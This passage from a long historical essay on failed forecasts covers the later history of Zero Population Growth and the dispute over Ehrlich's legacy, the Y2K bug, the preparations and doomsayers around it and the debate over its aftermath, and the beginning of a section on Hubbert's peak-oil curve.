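ZPG turned to teaching materials for schools and to family planning abroad. Governments changed their approach too when 179 countries agreed, at a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo, to base population policy on women's health, education and rights instead of numerical targets. ZPG renamed itself Population Connection in 2002. By then the goal in its old name had become a smaller part of its work, and people had been misreading the name since the 1972 film.

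The website menu above Population Connection's *Letters to the Editor, September 2026* (2026) lists climate change, women's empowerment, maternal health and diseases caught from animals as reasons to care about population. The organisation began by warning of too many births, and it now has to respond to American pronatalism, the movement to raise birth rates, which has its own page in the menu.

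### The argument after Ehrlich's death

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93 (Mongabay, *Paul Ehrlich, Population Bomb ecologist, dies at 93*, 2026). The New York Times wrote in the heading of its obituary that his predictions had "proved premature". Del Mastro's *'Cause He's Making Me Feel Like I've Never Been Born* (2026) and the Washington Examiner both objected. They had good reason to object on famine, because "premature" implies that the famines he predicted later came or soon will.

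In Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, the climate scientist Chris Field, a former colleague, credits Ehrlich's vision with creating the field of sustainability science. Dorling admired Ehrlich's early research, especially a 1964 paper with the botanist Peter Raven on how plants and butterflies shape each other's evolution, but added that Ehrlich never expressed regret about his influence on India and China.

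On 18 November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a tribute that called Ehrlich a visionary. Demsas replied on 3 December. She complained that the tribute gave only one paragraph to *The Population Bomb*, put quotation marks around "failed predictions", and left out his support for compulsory sterilisation in India. She contrasted Ehrlich with other scientists the journal had honoured with tributes, such as Stephen Hawking and Daniel Kahneman. In 2025 physicists confirmed a prediction about black holes that Hawking had made in 1971, and most of Kahneman's early findings on how people weigh risks have held up when other researchers repeated the experiments.

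Her headline, that Ehrlich was wrong about everything, is an exaggeration, given his work on butterflies. She also credits him with being unusually specific, so anyone can check his famine forecast. But her complaint about the tribute is fair. Ehrlich was famous mainly for a forecast, and a scientific journal that praised his vision should have told readers plainly that the forecast had failed.

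## The Y2K bug and the people who prepared for collapse, 1993 to 1999

People who expected computer failures to bring down society on 1 January 2000 were tied to that date, so they could not say afterwards that the collapse was merely late, as Ehrlich could always say of his famines. They started from a real computer fault, but they needed much less reliable estimates to argue that it would cause collapse.

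### The fault and where it came from

Programs that stored years as two digits often calculated a person's age by subtraction. For someone born in 1950, such a program would calculate 99 − 50 in 1999 and correctly get 49. In 2000 it would calculate 00 − 50 and get −50. A program that ignored the minus sign would get the correct age, 50, by luck, but it would give the age of someone born in 1930 as 30 instead of 70.

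Programs that sorted records by date or checked whether something had expired could go wrong in the same way, and some did years before 2000. In 1992 a school invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". Thomas (2017), who ran the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work in the 1990s, describes this case and several more serious ones in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*.

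Storing years as two digits made sense at first because a punched card had only 80 columns and, according to The New York Review of Books, computer memory cost about a million times as much in 1960 as in the late 1990s. But the practice continued for reasons other than cost. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin told Columbia Engineering that early computers could have handled two more characters per record, but many databases copied the old card layouts. Programmers also didn't expect their software to still be in use in 2000.

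In the late 1950s Robert Bemer, a programmer at IBM, devised a way to store four-digit years so that Mormons could computerise their family records. Time's *The History And The Hype* reports that IBM still used two-digit years in its System/360 computers, which dominated the industry in the 1960s, and that almost everyone else followed.

### Bemer, de Jager and the cost estimates

Bemer usually gets credit for the first published warning, which was very mild. His article *What's the Date?* (1971) is mostly about writing dates in the order year, month, day. A note near the end allows programmers to shorten the year to two digits and advises "extreme caution" when machines will process the result. It does not mention the year 2000. Bemer returned to the subject in a computer magazine in 1979 and was ridiculed.

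Peter de Jager, a Canadian, noticed the problem in the late 1970s while operating a banking system for IBM. His manager told him that somebody would fix it in time. In 1993 the trade magazine Computerworld published his article "Doomsday 2000", in which he compared the industry to a driver who can see the crash coming and can't stop. De Jager later said that he never repaired a line of code and only wanted people to test their systems, but he was willing to frighten them into it. In *You've got to be Kidding!*, de Jager (1997) asked readers to imagine every unrepaired program in the world going on strike, with no air traffic, no traffic lights and no deliveries to shops.

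By 1998 industry analysts estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, according to the Dallas Observer's *Bugged By the Millennium*, and lawsuits threatened to push the total past $1 trillion. Much depended on the price of repairing each line of code, which was $1 to $2 in 1996. People in the business expected a shortage of programmers to drive it above $4 by 1998. Thomas says it fell to a few cents instead, because automated tools became very good at finding and fixing dates. Countries and companies that had started late could then catch up. The forecasters had underestimated how fast repair tools would improve, as Ehrlich's advisers had underestimated how fast crop yields would rise.

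### How the repairs worked

A company first had to list everything that might use a date. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Software was often harder to track down than hardware. When Thomas addressed 60 IT directors from one large British group, none was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without adding errors. Programmers had made changes in private copies, kept no records and left.

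The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits. This was slow because a bank might have 50,000 programs, and changing one meant also changing the programs that supplied its input or used its output, sometimes including a supplier's.

Windowing, which was cheaper, kept two-digit years in the data and had the program work out the century from a rule. For example, 00 to 19 might mean 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 might mean 1920 to 1999. The program would then correctly calculate that someone born in 1950 turned 50 in 2000, but it would read a birth year of 1915 as 2015. Two companies with different cut-offs could also read the same record differently, and the fault would return when the real date reached the end of the window.

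Engineers then tested the result by setting clocks forward. Chrysler tried this at a Michigan car plant in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. When a Swedish nuclear plant did the same in 1998, its computers failed to recognise the date and shut down the reactor. These tests are good evidence that the fault could stop machinery as well as print wrong dates. They also gave the owners a chance to fix it at a time they chose.

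### From a fault to a forecast of collapse

The pessimists worried especially about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory controls. A British government report counted about 7 billion of these systems worldwide in 1996, and research the next year found that about 5% failed Y2K tests. Together, these figures imply 350 million faulty devices, far too many to find in time. But failure rates varied widely. The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers and found that only 83 used dates. About three of those had a fault, or 0.4% of all the controllers tested. More sophisticated systems failed at rates of 50 to 80%.

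Not every Y2K fault would stop a program from running. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* describes a consultancy that tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2% could go wrong in some way. That figure included packages that made "the odd mistake" as well as those that would not run.

Even a few breakdowns might matter if they spread. Bill Wachel, a Dallas computer consultant, said that without electricity, petrol pumps would stop, then delivery lorries would stop, and grocery shelves would be empty within days. He thought this possible but not probable. General Motors had 100,000 suppliers and kept few spare parts, so one supplier's failure could halt its assembly lines. Its head of information technology reported "catastrophic problems" at every factory, including robots that froze when tested with the new date.

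Ed Yourdon, a well-known software consultant, had long written about why software projects finish late. The Y2K repairs were a vast set of software projects with a deadline that nobody could postpone. This was probably the pessimists' best argument, and few programmers would have disputed its premise.

The inference from late projects to collapse is weaker. Suppose a town relies on 100 systems, each with an independent 99% chance of working on 1 January 2000. The chance that all of them work is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so some failure is likely. But if staff can work around nine failures out of ten, the chance of avoiding a lasting failure is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Electricity companies had practice working around failures because storms regularly damage their equipment.

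Yourdon sometimes skipped this step. In an interview in Hanegraaff (1999), *High-Tech Apocalypse?*, he said that the country's 8,000 utilities were not all ready and concluded, "There will be a national power outage." Some of the 8,000 were almost certain to be unready, but a few unready utilities would not cause a national outage.

The pessimists could reply that workarounds depend on outside help, which would be scarce if everything failed on the same night. An official of the Salvation Army, which often responds to disasters, had the same worry. The astronomer Clifford Stoll was not persuaded, and pointed out that computers had been getting dates wrong for decades without serious harm. That was fair evidence about ordinary errors, but those errors had not happened all at once.

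### What the different groups expected and wanted

Yourdon's *Time Bomb 2000* was in its 12th printing by January 1999. He moved from Manhattan to an adobe house with solar panels near Taos, New Mexico, where he said he could control his environment (Time's *The End Of The World As We Know It?*). He had predicted that New York would "resemble Beirut" within days of the start of 2000. Some working programmers left for the country with dried food and rifles. Leon Kappelman, a Texas professor who co-chaired a national group of Y2K programmers, said the people who fled were cowards for leaving the repairs to others.

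Gary North, who ran one of the largest Y2K websites, hoped for the collapse. He was a Christian Reconstructionist, part of a small movement that wants society to live under Old Testament law, including the death penalty for adultery and blasphemy. Reconstructionists expect Christians to build a godly society before Christ returns, so North did not expect the world to end in 2000. He thought the bug would destroy every national government in the West and called this a deliverance.

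Many evangelical broadcasters and authors believed instead that Christ would return after a time of chaos under the Antichrist. Chuck Missler told Christian booksellers that President Clinton might declare martial law and cancel the 2000 election, and that a global leader would then arise. The television preacher Jerry Falwell warned that God might use 1 January 2000 to judge the nation, but he told Christianity Today that he himself would only store water and canned goods and perhaps buy a generator.

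Other Christians wanted to help their neighbours. Shaunti Feldhahn, a former Wall Street analyst, founded the Joseph Project 2000 to prepare churches to help their communities. The Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, told members not to hoard food or withdraw their savings. The Tahoe Daily Tribune found that most of the hundreds of Christian websites about Y2K recommended a balanced response.

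Sociologists who studied these churches traced the differences partly to beliefs about the end times. *Y2K, The Apocalypse, and Evangelical Christianity* (McMinn, 2001) identified five interpretations of the bug and three strategies that Protestant churches adopted. For *Techno-Armageddon* (2002), Tapia read the periodicals of one Christian subculture and interviewed its members in the summer of 1999 and again in January 2000. She found that they drew on secular as well as religious ideas about the end of an age. Both studies suggest that people fitted the bug into beliefs they already held, though studies of religious groups can't show how common this was among everyone who prepared.

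Y2K preparation also had supporters outside churches. J. D. Belanger wrote in Countryside, a magazine for people who live off the land, that his greatest fear was that Y2K would be "a dud". On the left, Tom Atlee of the Co-Intelligence Institute set up a website about using Y2K for personal and social change. Paloma O'Riley, a former Navy computer security specialist, helped organise more than 200 local groups through her online Cassandra Project. Bob Stilger, a community organiser in Washington State, wanted neighbours to meet and plan together, which would be useful whatever happened.

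### Lunch at Denny's

In the late summer of 1998, 22 people met for lunch at a Denny's restaurant in Dallas to discuss alternatives to mains electricity. Four local Christians had set up the group, which met every week. A guest speaker who lived in a straw house advised diesel over propane. He suggested renting a propane tank instead of buying one because, he said, the company would soon be bankrupt. He also warned that the fuel people had when the collapse came might have to last five years.

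A property appraiser named Kelly thought people preparing for Y2K should worry less about power and more about food and security. He and his wife had bought land in the mountains of Oklahoma and meant to keep the location secret. He said he had been convinced by an article by Edward Yardeni, a bank economist who put the chance of a global recession at 70%. But the couple had already hoped to live somewhere more remote one day. Penny, a customer of a nearby food seller, studied Y2K online for six months before deciding to leave for the country, and she too had already wanted to move. For people like these, the forecast seems to have hastened a move they already wanted to make.

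Not far away, Wachel ran a monthly meeting at a cafeteria where managers from local companies compared the faults they were finding. They had access to much better information about the same bug.

### Wheat, wood stoves and new homes

Walton Feed, a Mormon-owned company in Idaho, sold a basic package of wheat and beans for $300 and a "deluxe" year's supply for $945. Some of its products were on back order for six months. At Lehman's, an Ohio shop that had long supplied Amish families, sales of non-electric goods doubled. Staff had to explain to some new customers that a dryer vent would not work as a chimney for a wood stove. The manager estimated that most Y2K shoppers were preparing for a temporary disruption, and that only about two a week were moving to a remote place to live without electricity (Trollinger, *Better Safe than Sorry?*, 2000).

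In a few places, people moved as a group. In Lynnwood, near Seattle, 17 of the 40 families in one church put their homes on the market and left for rural Colville, about 200 miles away. Their pastor had been reading North's website. One member said that her husband had stockpiled guns and ammunition, and that their marriage broke up partly because he wanted to go.

Many people defended their preparations as insurance. "You insure your car, don't you?" asked a woman at the Dallas lunch who was storing food. This is a good argument for storing tinned food, which a family can eat later if nothing happens. It is much weaker for selling a house or leaving a spouse, which may do more harm than it is likely to prevent. Like Ehrlich's wager, the argument then ignores what people lose if the forecast is wrong.

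### Arguing online, and what counted as evidence

Believers called the expected collapse TEOTWAWKI, for "the end of the world as we know it". *Millennium countdown* (Cimino, 1999) notes that some called themselves "doomers". They called optimists "pollies", short for Pollyannas. North's site held more than 2,500 documents by early 1999, mostly links to other people's reports with his comments. LA Weekly recommended it for the links and pointed out that North's religion did not make him wrong about computers. A critic at the Christian Research Institute complained that North took officials' statements out of context to argue that everything that could go wrong would.

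Doomers had some reason to distrust official assurances. Wachel warned that fear of lawsuits would stop any company from admitting it was going to miss the deadline. Many firms had in fact started late. A US Senate report criticised companies and countries that played down real problems, along with "sensationalists" who spread rumours of massive failures (Gallup). But some doomers also treated emergency planning as a sign of coming martial law, and officials could not reassure people who took both assurances and preparations as evidence of trouble.

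Some people also profited from the alarm. Bruce and Phyllis Hopkins, who sold dried food from their home near Dallas, had once considered $1,500 a good month but expected $250,000 in sales in August 1998. North charged $225 for two years of his newsletter and promised subscribers a list of 15 stocks that would benefit from the crisis. Bemer came out of retirement to sell a repair product. Thomas recalls suppliers who refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to replace it. But profit is a poor explanation for the whole alarm, because General Motors expected to spend up to $550 million of its own money and had every reason to want to spend less.

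Better evidence about the repairs became available during 1999. Programs that handled future dates had to process dates in 2000 before that year began, and most American states started their 2000 financial year on 1 July 1999. If the repairs had been failing badly, breakdowns should have become more common through 1999. Thomas noticed that they had not and grew confident, though he still stored dried food and filled his baths with water. De Jager told a newspaper that he had no survival supplies to photograph, only the two weeks of food that any sensible Canadian keeps for blizzards. Both men revised their views before the deadline in response to evidence. North, by contrast, wrote in April 1999 that it was "impossible for everyone to get through Y2K alive".

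### How many people stockpiled

Published figures range from 7% to 42%, mainly because pollsters asked different questions at different times. In the polls reported by Gallup (1999), pollsters asked half the sample directly about storing food and water, and asked the other half to name their precautions without prompting.

| Date of poll | Expected major problems | Would stockpile food and water, when asked directly | Named storing food without prompting |
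|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | 34% | 26% | not asked |
| March 1999 | 21% | 39% | 22% |
| August 1999 | 11% | 36% | 21% |
| November 1999 | 12% | 40% | 23% |
| December 1999 | 7% | 42% | 20% |

One table in Gallup's November release lists 65% for stockpiling in December 1998, but this appears to be a misprint, since the release's summary lists 26%. In a YouGov poll many years later, only 7% of Americans aged 30 or over remembered their families stockpiling supplies. Some respondents had been children at the time, and others had probably forgotten small purchases such as extra bottled water.

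Stockpiling rose, or at least held steady, while fear fell sharply. Some officials advised people to stock up as they would for a bad storm, and many probably did so without expecting a collapse. Pollsters did not ask how much anyone stored, so a family with six cans of soup counted the same as one with a year's supply of wheat. The share who expected a total economic breakdown is a better guide to how many people expected collapse. It fell from 4% in December 1998 to 1% a year later. That would still be about two million adults, although a sample of 1,010 people cannot measure so small a group precisely.

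Most of the public believed the reassurances. Between December 1998 and August 1999, confidence that the federal government would be ready rose from 68% to 81%, and confidence in large companies rose from 82% to 91% (Gallup). On 31 December John Koskinen, who led the federal effort, said there were no reports of significant changes in purchases of food, medicine or petrol, according to Tedium (2016). De Jager spent that night on a flight from Chicago to London because reporters had kept asking him whether it would be safe to fly, and he had decided that being on a plane was the only way to stop them.

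## After 1 January 2000: was the Y2K disaster prevented or imagined?

Computers failed in dozens of countries in the first weeks of 2000, but staff fixed most of the faults quickly, and no country suffered a lasting loss of electricity, banking or food. Officials and programmers said their repairs had prevented a disaster, while sceptics replied that there had been little to prevent.

### What failed, and what it cost

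The most detailed list of failures is in the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Many were trivial. Korea University issued graduation certificates dated 1900, and a utility in Knoxville, Tennessee, printed hundreds of bills due in 1900 or 2099. According to WORLD's *'Feeling a little let down'*, a video shop in Albany charged a customer $91,250 for a tape that its computer recorded as a century overdue.

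Other failures disrupted services. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay to $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The Navajo Nation's police had to dispatch officers by hand until 19 January because seven of their eight servers had failed. An American spy satellite system broke down, a nuclear plant in Ukraine cut its output by 45%, and 8,900 people in the Russian far east lost their heating when a boiler pump stopped.

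The committee could not confirm that the date change had caused every incident. Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's* notes that many failures blamed on Y2K turned out to be ordinary faults. But the list is probably incomplete, because companies had no reason to publicise their mistakes. Australia, Britain and 30 other countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found some there.

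One of the most harmful failures came to light only later. From January to May 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Four women had babies with the condition after the hospital had told them they were at low risk.

Estimates of the cost of Y2K preparation vary widely. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, while the research firm Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide figures range from more than $250 billion, in Scientific American's *Y2What?*, to $500 billion. Some of this money paid for new computers that companies would soon have bought anyway. The computer scientist Peter Norvig predicted in 1999 that the upgrades would pay for themselves within three years. But Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 American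 department stores, blamed its bankruptcy partly on a $10 million Y2K bill.

### Countries and firms that did little

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent on Y2K preparation was wasted. He favoured repairing in advance only the few systems that had to run without interruption and fixing the rest when they broke, a policy called "fix on failure".

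Italy is his main example. Its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the head of that body thought only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year. Yet Italy's failures were mostly minor, such as a court in Bari accidentally erasing its 1999 data. People often make the same argument about Russia, which had telephone failures in two areas, and South Korea, where about 900 families lost their heating. Many of America's 23 million small businesses were also unprepared, and few reported trouble. These cases are better evidence of how serious the threat was than the quiet night in well-prepared places, where repairs could explain the lack of failures.

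Defenders of the repairs reply that the unprepared countries did more than outsiders realised. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K, in December 1998, and John Koskinen, who led the American effort, thought half of them weren't sure why they were there. By June 1999, nearly all of the 170 countries at the second meeting had begun serious national programmes. Multinational companies also made repairs at their foreign sites. Yourdon (2000) pointed out in *Jan 1, 2000 Assessment of the Y2K Situation* that some countries set their computers' clocks back and that Russia ran its electricity system by hand on New Year's Eve.

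Starting late also made the work cheaper. Early starters had found that serious faults in embedded chips were confined to a few kinds of equipment, so others did not have to repeat the search. *Reflection on Y2K* (Young, 2000) describes surveys in which even companies that started late usually met the deadline. The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each, and its figures included $318 for Sweden and $2 for Bulgaria. The Center suggested that countries that depended more on computers spent more, but this can't explain much of the gap, because the figures already allow for the number of systems. Falling prices could explain more of it, since a drop from $1.50 to three cents per line of code would make the same work 50 times cheaper.

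Quiggin was not persuaded. He argued that if safety required checking vast numbers of individual devices, Italy could not have relied on American work, and that countries with more old machines should have had more failures. He also argued that if relying on other countries' work was enough, Australia could have done the same. This last point is fair with hindsight, but somebody had to do the early testing, and in 1996 people in the industry expected repairs to become more expensive.

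### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

The most useful comparison is between repaired and unrepaired copies of the same system, and the Senate committee recorded a few such cases. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software charged customers twice. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings because nobody had installed the supplier's upgrade. The fault was therefore real and suppliers had a fix for it, but the damage was limited even where nobody had installed the fix.

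Surveys after 1 January 2000 found malfunctions at more than 15% of small firms in France and about 5% of private firms in Britain, which had the larger repair programme. This difference fits with repairs having worked, though the surveys covered different kinds of firms. Even a 15% failure rate would not justify checking everything. If a malfunction cost a small firm $1,000, the expected loss would be $150, so paying a consultant $500 to prevent it would make no sense.

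Fixing on failure is riskier for a factory or hospital. Thomas describes an aluminium plant whose software subtracted the number of days already counted that year from 366. On 31 December 1996, the last day of a leap year, the answer was zero, which the program could not handle. The plant shut down, which damaged its equipment and delayed production for a long time. This was a leap-year fault, not a two-digit one, but it shows that a small date error could do expensive damage. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania were able to override the same software by hand only because they heard about the first failure in time. Fixing on failure would not have worked in Sheffield, where nobody noticed the failure for months.

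Other evidence suggests that experts overestimated the harm a typical fault would do. Yourdon reported that outside checkers usually found 100 to 1,000 missed Y2K errors in every million lines of repaired code, and rated 30 to 40% of them moderate to serious. At that rate, a company with ten million lines would have had 300 to 4,000 moderate to serious errors left after its repairs. The checkers' clients presumably fixed many of the errors found, but most companies never had their code checked this way, and it still caused few serious failures.

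The forecasts for embedded chips were even further off. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3% to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001%. Across the world's 7 billion chips, that lowered the expected number of failures from at least 140 million to about 70,000.

Quiggin thought the absence of critical failures in 1999 should have shown, before 1 January 2000, that no disaster was coming. Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many afterwards. Since no critical failures had occurred that year, none should have been expected later. This is a good argument about accounting software, which was already processing dates in 2000 during 1999. It is weaker for embedded chips, because many of their clocks would not reach 2000 until midnight on 31 December.

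A government could have learned much more by keeping a sample of unrepaired programs, running them with the date set forward, and recording how many stopped and how long they took to fix. Quiggin found no serious evaluation. Australia's preparations cost an estimated A$12 billion, and the official account of them was 17 pages long.

Repairing core systems was justified, and Quiggin accepted this for systems that had to run continuously. Much of the checking elsewhere was probably wasteful. Koskinen believed that the world as we know it would have ended if all repairs had stopped two years early. Nobody can test that claim directly, because no large economy left its banks unrepaired. Yourdon and North's forecasts of social collapse deserve a much harsher verdict than the repairs and checks. They knew about the repairs and predicted disaster anyway, so the success of the repairs cannot vindicate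 them.

### What the believers did next

Yourdon had predicted a year of disruption followed by a decade of depression, but on 1 January his electricity and phone in Taos still worked, and his inbox was full of questions. He wrote that the problems might have been fixed, exaggerated, hidden, or not yet visible. His family was delighted not to have to live on tuna and rice, but he kept the food for snowstorms and had "no regrets or apologies", comparing his precautions to a year of unused insurance. In a later essay, quoted by Glasner (2000), in *Y2K Worrywarts Look Back*, he wrote, "I was wrong about Y2K." He still thought he had judged the size of the problem correctly and had only underestimated how much of it people would repair. By 30 June, Yourdon (2000), in *Year 2000 Postmortem*, thought it safe to declare victory.

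He also said that for a few people, the threat had brought "a profound and permanent change" by making them re-examine their lives (quoted in Cimino, 2000, *Millennialists delayed but not defeated*). That may well be true of someone who had left Manhattan for the desert, but such a change is not evidence that the forecast was reasonable.

On 3 January North was still warning about supply chains and the spread of bad data. Two days later he wrote that his "assessment of the threat, as things have played out, was incorrect", in a statement that McCullagh (2000) circulated as *Gary North responds to my Y2K article*. He was puzzled that organisations that had spent almost nothing were doing as well as Microsoft. He added that the authorities had also been wrong, because they had expected at least some blackouts. But he admitted that they had been closer to the truth than he had.

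One of North's critics, Thomas Ice, complained in *Y2K Whimper and the New Millennium* (2000) that North had called the bug God's judgment and never repented of it. Ice had correctly predicted that Y2K would come to nothing, but he expected a different apocalypse. Accounts differ on what North did with his old forecasts. Cimino says he took down those about a return to nineteenth-century life but kept a regular "Glitch report". eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* credits him with leaving all his Y2K work online. North kept warning of financial catastrophe, according to *Died* (2022), his obituary in Christianity Today.

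Michael Hyatt, who had written several Christian books about Y2K, told his online readers that they were probably "feeling a little let down". He said it would take weeks or months to judge the damage, because bad data could still spread between systems. He and another author, Karen Anderson, were soon getting hate mail from fellow Christians, according to Christianity Today. Shaunti Feldhahn, who had urged churches to prepare to help their neighbours, received a message telling her and her husband to repent. She had given most of the royalties from about 250,000 books to her church and her charity, so the charge of profiteering hardly applied to her.

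Dennis Olson, an engineer in Wisconsin, had spent a thousand hours studying the danger online. He and his family were left with $20,000 of supplies, including 175 pounds of pasta and 400 boxes of Hamburger Helper, a packaged dinner mix. A survival shop in California refused to take back Y2K goods because the returns could have ruined it. In Virginia, some of the 22 families at a rural refuge called Rivendell were still worried, and its founder said he would wait three months before deciding the danger was over.

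### Why the movement ended so quickly

People who still expected trouble after 1 January pointed to the first working Monday, the first payroll, the leap day on 29 February and the end of the quarter on 31 March, which was about as long as anyone could reasonably wait. Each date passed without a crisis. By May, Glasner found many of the doom websites full of broken links and dead email addresses. According to *Y2K*, the television presenter Robert Cringely received about 700 heated emails, mostly from survivalists, after playing down the danger in a programme, but heard from none of the senders after 1 January.

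A few people then warned of new dates. The Year 2000 Institute pointed to the switch to the euro and to 8 September 2001, when the Unix operating system's count of seconds since the start of 1970 would reach one billion and need a tenth digit. Some programs could not handle the extra digit, and one programmer later recalled finding this fault in a medical laboratory's software. But few people outside the trade had heard of Unix time, and far fewer programs were at risk than from two-digit years. A similar problem will come in 2038, when many older systems will reach the largest number of seconds they can count, 2³¹ − 1, or about 68 years.

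Y2K believers could not postpone their forecast as Ehrlich had, because it was tied to a date rather than to gradual changes in population and harvests. They could change the predicted severity or mechanism, as Hyatt did when he shifted to predicting that data errors would spread, but the revised forecasts also required visible failures within months.

A movement does not always end when its predicted date passes. Some Millerites decided that the event they had expected in 1844 had taken place in heaven, and went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Y2K believers, however, had predicted failures that anyone could check for, such as power cuts. A handful still claimed, according to Quiggin's *Y2K*, that the system had collapsed and the authorities were hiding it, but this was hard to believe when bank cards still worked.

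The Y2K movement also had little organisation to preserve. ZPG had staff, chapters and related causes to take up, while many Y2K believers knew each other only through websites. Believers with a wider purpose kept pursuing it. Feldhahn considered joining a national alliance of church charities, and North kept his hope of a society under biblical law. Very few believers defended the date-specific forecast for long, though some kept the worldview that had made it attractive.

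### What officials and programmers learned

Many organisations made their first complete list of their computer systems because of Y2K. Even the US Defense Department had not known how many essential systems it had. The Senate's Y2K committee wanted to use this knowledge to defend against hackers, who had blocked access to several large commercial websites in February 2000. The committee disbanded on 29 February, and its chairman, Robert Bennett, asked President Clinton to keep the White House's Y2K command centre open for the same purpose, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

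The International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded that the officials in charge of each country's repairs had nearly always predicted the outcome better than outsiders. These officials tended to be cautious because they would have to answer for any failure, though outsiders had dismissed their reassurances as self-serving. Outsiders also often failed to ask what would happen if a system was not ready. In electrical and telephone equipment, a Y2K "failure" often gave managers wrong information without stopping the service. The Center was praising its own colleagues, but events had supported them. A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, complained that prominent forecasters such as the bank economist Edward Yardeni had no apparent experience of writing or maintaining software.

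Quiggin drew a different lesson, about the incentives managers faced. A manager who waited and was unlucky risked blame and, especially in English-speaking countries, a lawsuit, while nobody would blame one who spent too much. Writers like North made this worse by making even the most expensive repair programme look moderate in comparison. Quiggin proposed officially appointing someone to argue against the consensus, like the "devil's advocate" the Catholic Church once used when considering someone for sainthood.

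Programmers and officials resented the suggestion that they had fixed an imaginary problem. W. Brian Arthur (2000), in *The last word on Y2K*, imagined a medieval town that hired rat preventers after people spotted some rats, then complained about the expense because no rats came. The historian Zachary Loeb, interviewed in KSJD's *Y2K*, said that when people do what is needed to avoid a crisis, others often remember it "as being a joke". He noted that by early 1999 the experts doing the repairs were predicting only minor disruption, while the public remembers cartoons of falling planes. Quiggin agreed with programmers among his readers about large organisations, but said they seemed untroubled by the time and money that others had wasted. He had sat on the board of a government body that mostly published reports, where the official advice included checking the microwave ovens.

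## The peak oil forecast and The Oil Drum, 1998 to 2008

Peak oil forecasters also named dates, but they calculated theirs from a production curve. The date depended on ultimate recovery, the total amount of oil a region will ever produce, which nobody could measure. Changing the estimate of ultimate recovery could move the peak by many years.

### From a curve to a straight line

Hubbert started from two assumptions. Output of a finite resource begins and ends at zero, and the area under the curve in between equals ultimate recovery. Many shapes satisfy both conditions. Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand and only formally adopted the logistic equation in 1982, according to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. In the logistic version, cumulative output Q grows as

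Q(t) = U / (1 + e^(−a(t − T)))

where U is ultimate recovery, T is the year of the peak, and a is the growth rate at the very beginning, when almost all the oil is still in the ground. Yearly output P is the rate at which Q grows, so differentiating gives P = aQ(1 − Q/U). Dividing by Q gives

P/Q = a(1 − Q/U)

which is a straight line. A forecaster plots P/Q against Q for each past year, draws a line through the points, and extends it until it reaches zero, where Q equals U. Output peaks when Q is half of U, at a height of aU/4.

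If U is 2,000 billion barrels and a is 0.05, output peaks at 25 billion barrels a year when Q reaches 1,000 billion, roughly the amount the world had produced by 2005. If U is 3,000 billion, the midpoint comes 500 billion barrels later. Producing that much more oil at 27 to 28 billion barrels a year would take about 18 years, so the peak would come around 2023.

The right estimate can't be determined from one year's figures. Output of 25 billion barrels when Q is 1,000 billion also fits a U of 3,000 billion, if a is 0.0375. Choosing between estimates depends on the slope of the earlier points, which wars, embargoes and price changes had all affected. Ergobalance (2008), a blog on energy, reported that two versions of the method put the world's ultimate recovery at about 2,000 billion and 2,634 billion barrels. Under the higher estimate, the world would reach the halfway point more than 11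 years later.

### Hubbert's record

Hubbert forecast that American oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970. The earlier date assumed that 150 billion barrels would ultimately be recovered, and the later date assumed 200 billion. He preferred the lower estimate and seems to have considered the higher one a generous upper limit, so his most famous success, the 1970 date, came from the estimate he thought less likely.

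Hubbert was less accurate about how much oil would be produced. Vaclav Smil, who studies energy, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* that the 1970 peak was nearly 20% higher than Hubbert had predicted. By 2000 the United States was producing 2.3 times as much as his curve implied. His world forecast was worse, because he assumed a total supply of 1,250 billion barrels and a peak around 2000 of about 13 billion barrels a year, roughly half of what the world produced in 2000.

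Hubbert also knew that a region's output could peak more than once. In 1956 he discussed Illinois, where a second peak was about four times as high as the first because companies had begun exploring with seismographs. But he drew a curve with a single peak for the whole country. Deming concludes that such a curve has little or no predictive value.

That seems too harsh, since American output did fall for most of the next 38 years. In Resilience's *M. King Hubbert's Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* (2006), the Texas petroleum geologist Jeffrey Brown and a researcher who called himself Khebab tested the straight-line method. Using figures only up to 1970, they estimated that the United States without Alaska and Hawaii would produce 78.5 billion barrels of oil from then until 2004. It actually produced 79.5 billion.

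The fit is impressive, but Brown and Khebab already knew that the region had peaked in 1970, and they could choose which years to include. Oil & Gas Journal's *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY-1* reports tests on two large American oil basins, one in California and the other in Texas and New Mexico. In both, the method underestimated the amount of oil that companies would recover.

### Campbell and Laherrère

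The idea reached a wide audience through *The End of Cheap Oil*, a 1998 Scientific American article by the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère. Each had worked in the oil industry for more than 40 years, and they had access to a private database of about 18,000 oil fields. Laherrère recalls in *Revisiting “The End of Cheap Oil”* (Resilience, 2008) that the magazine paid them $500 each.

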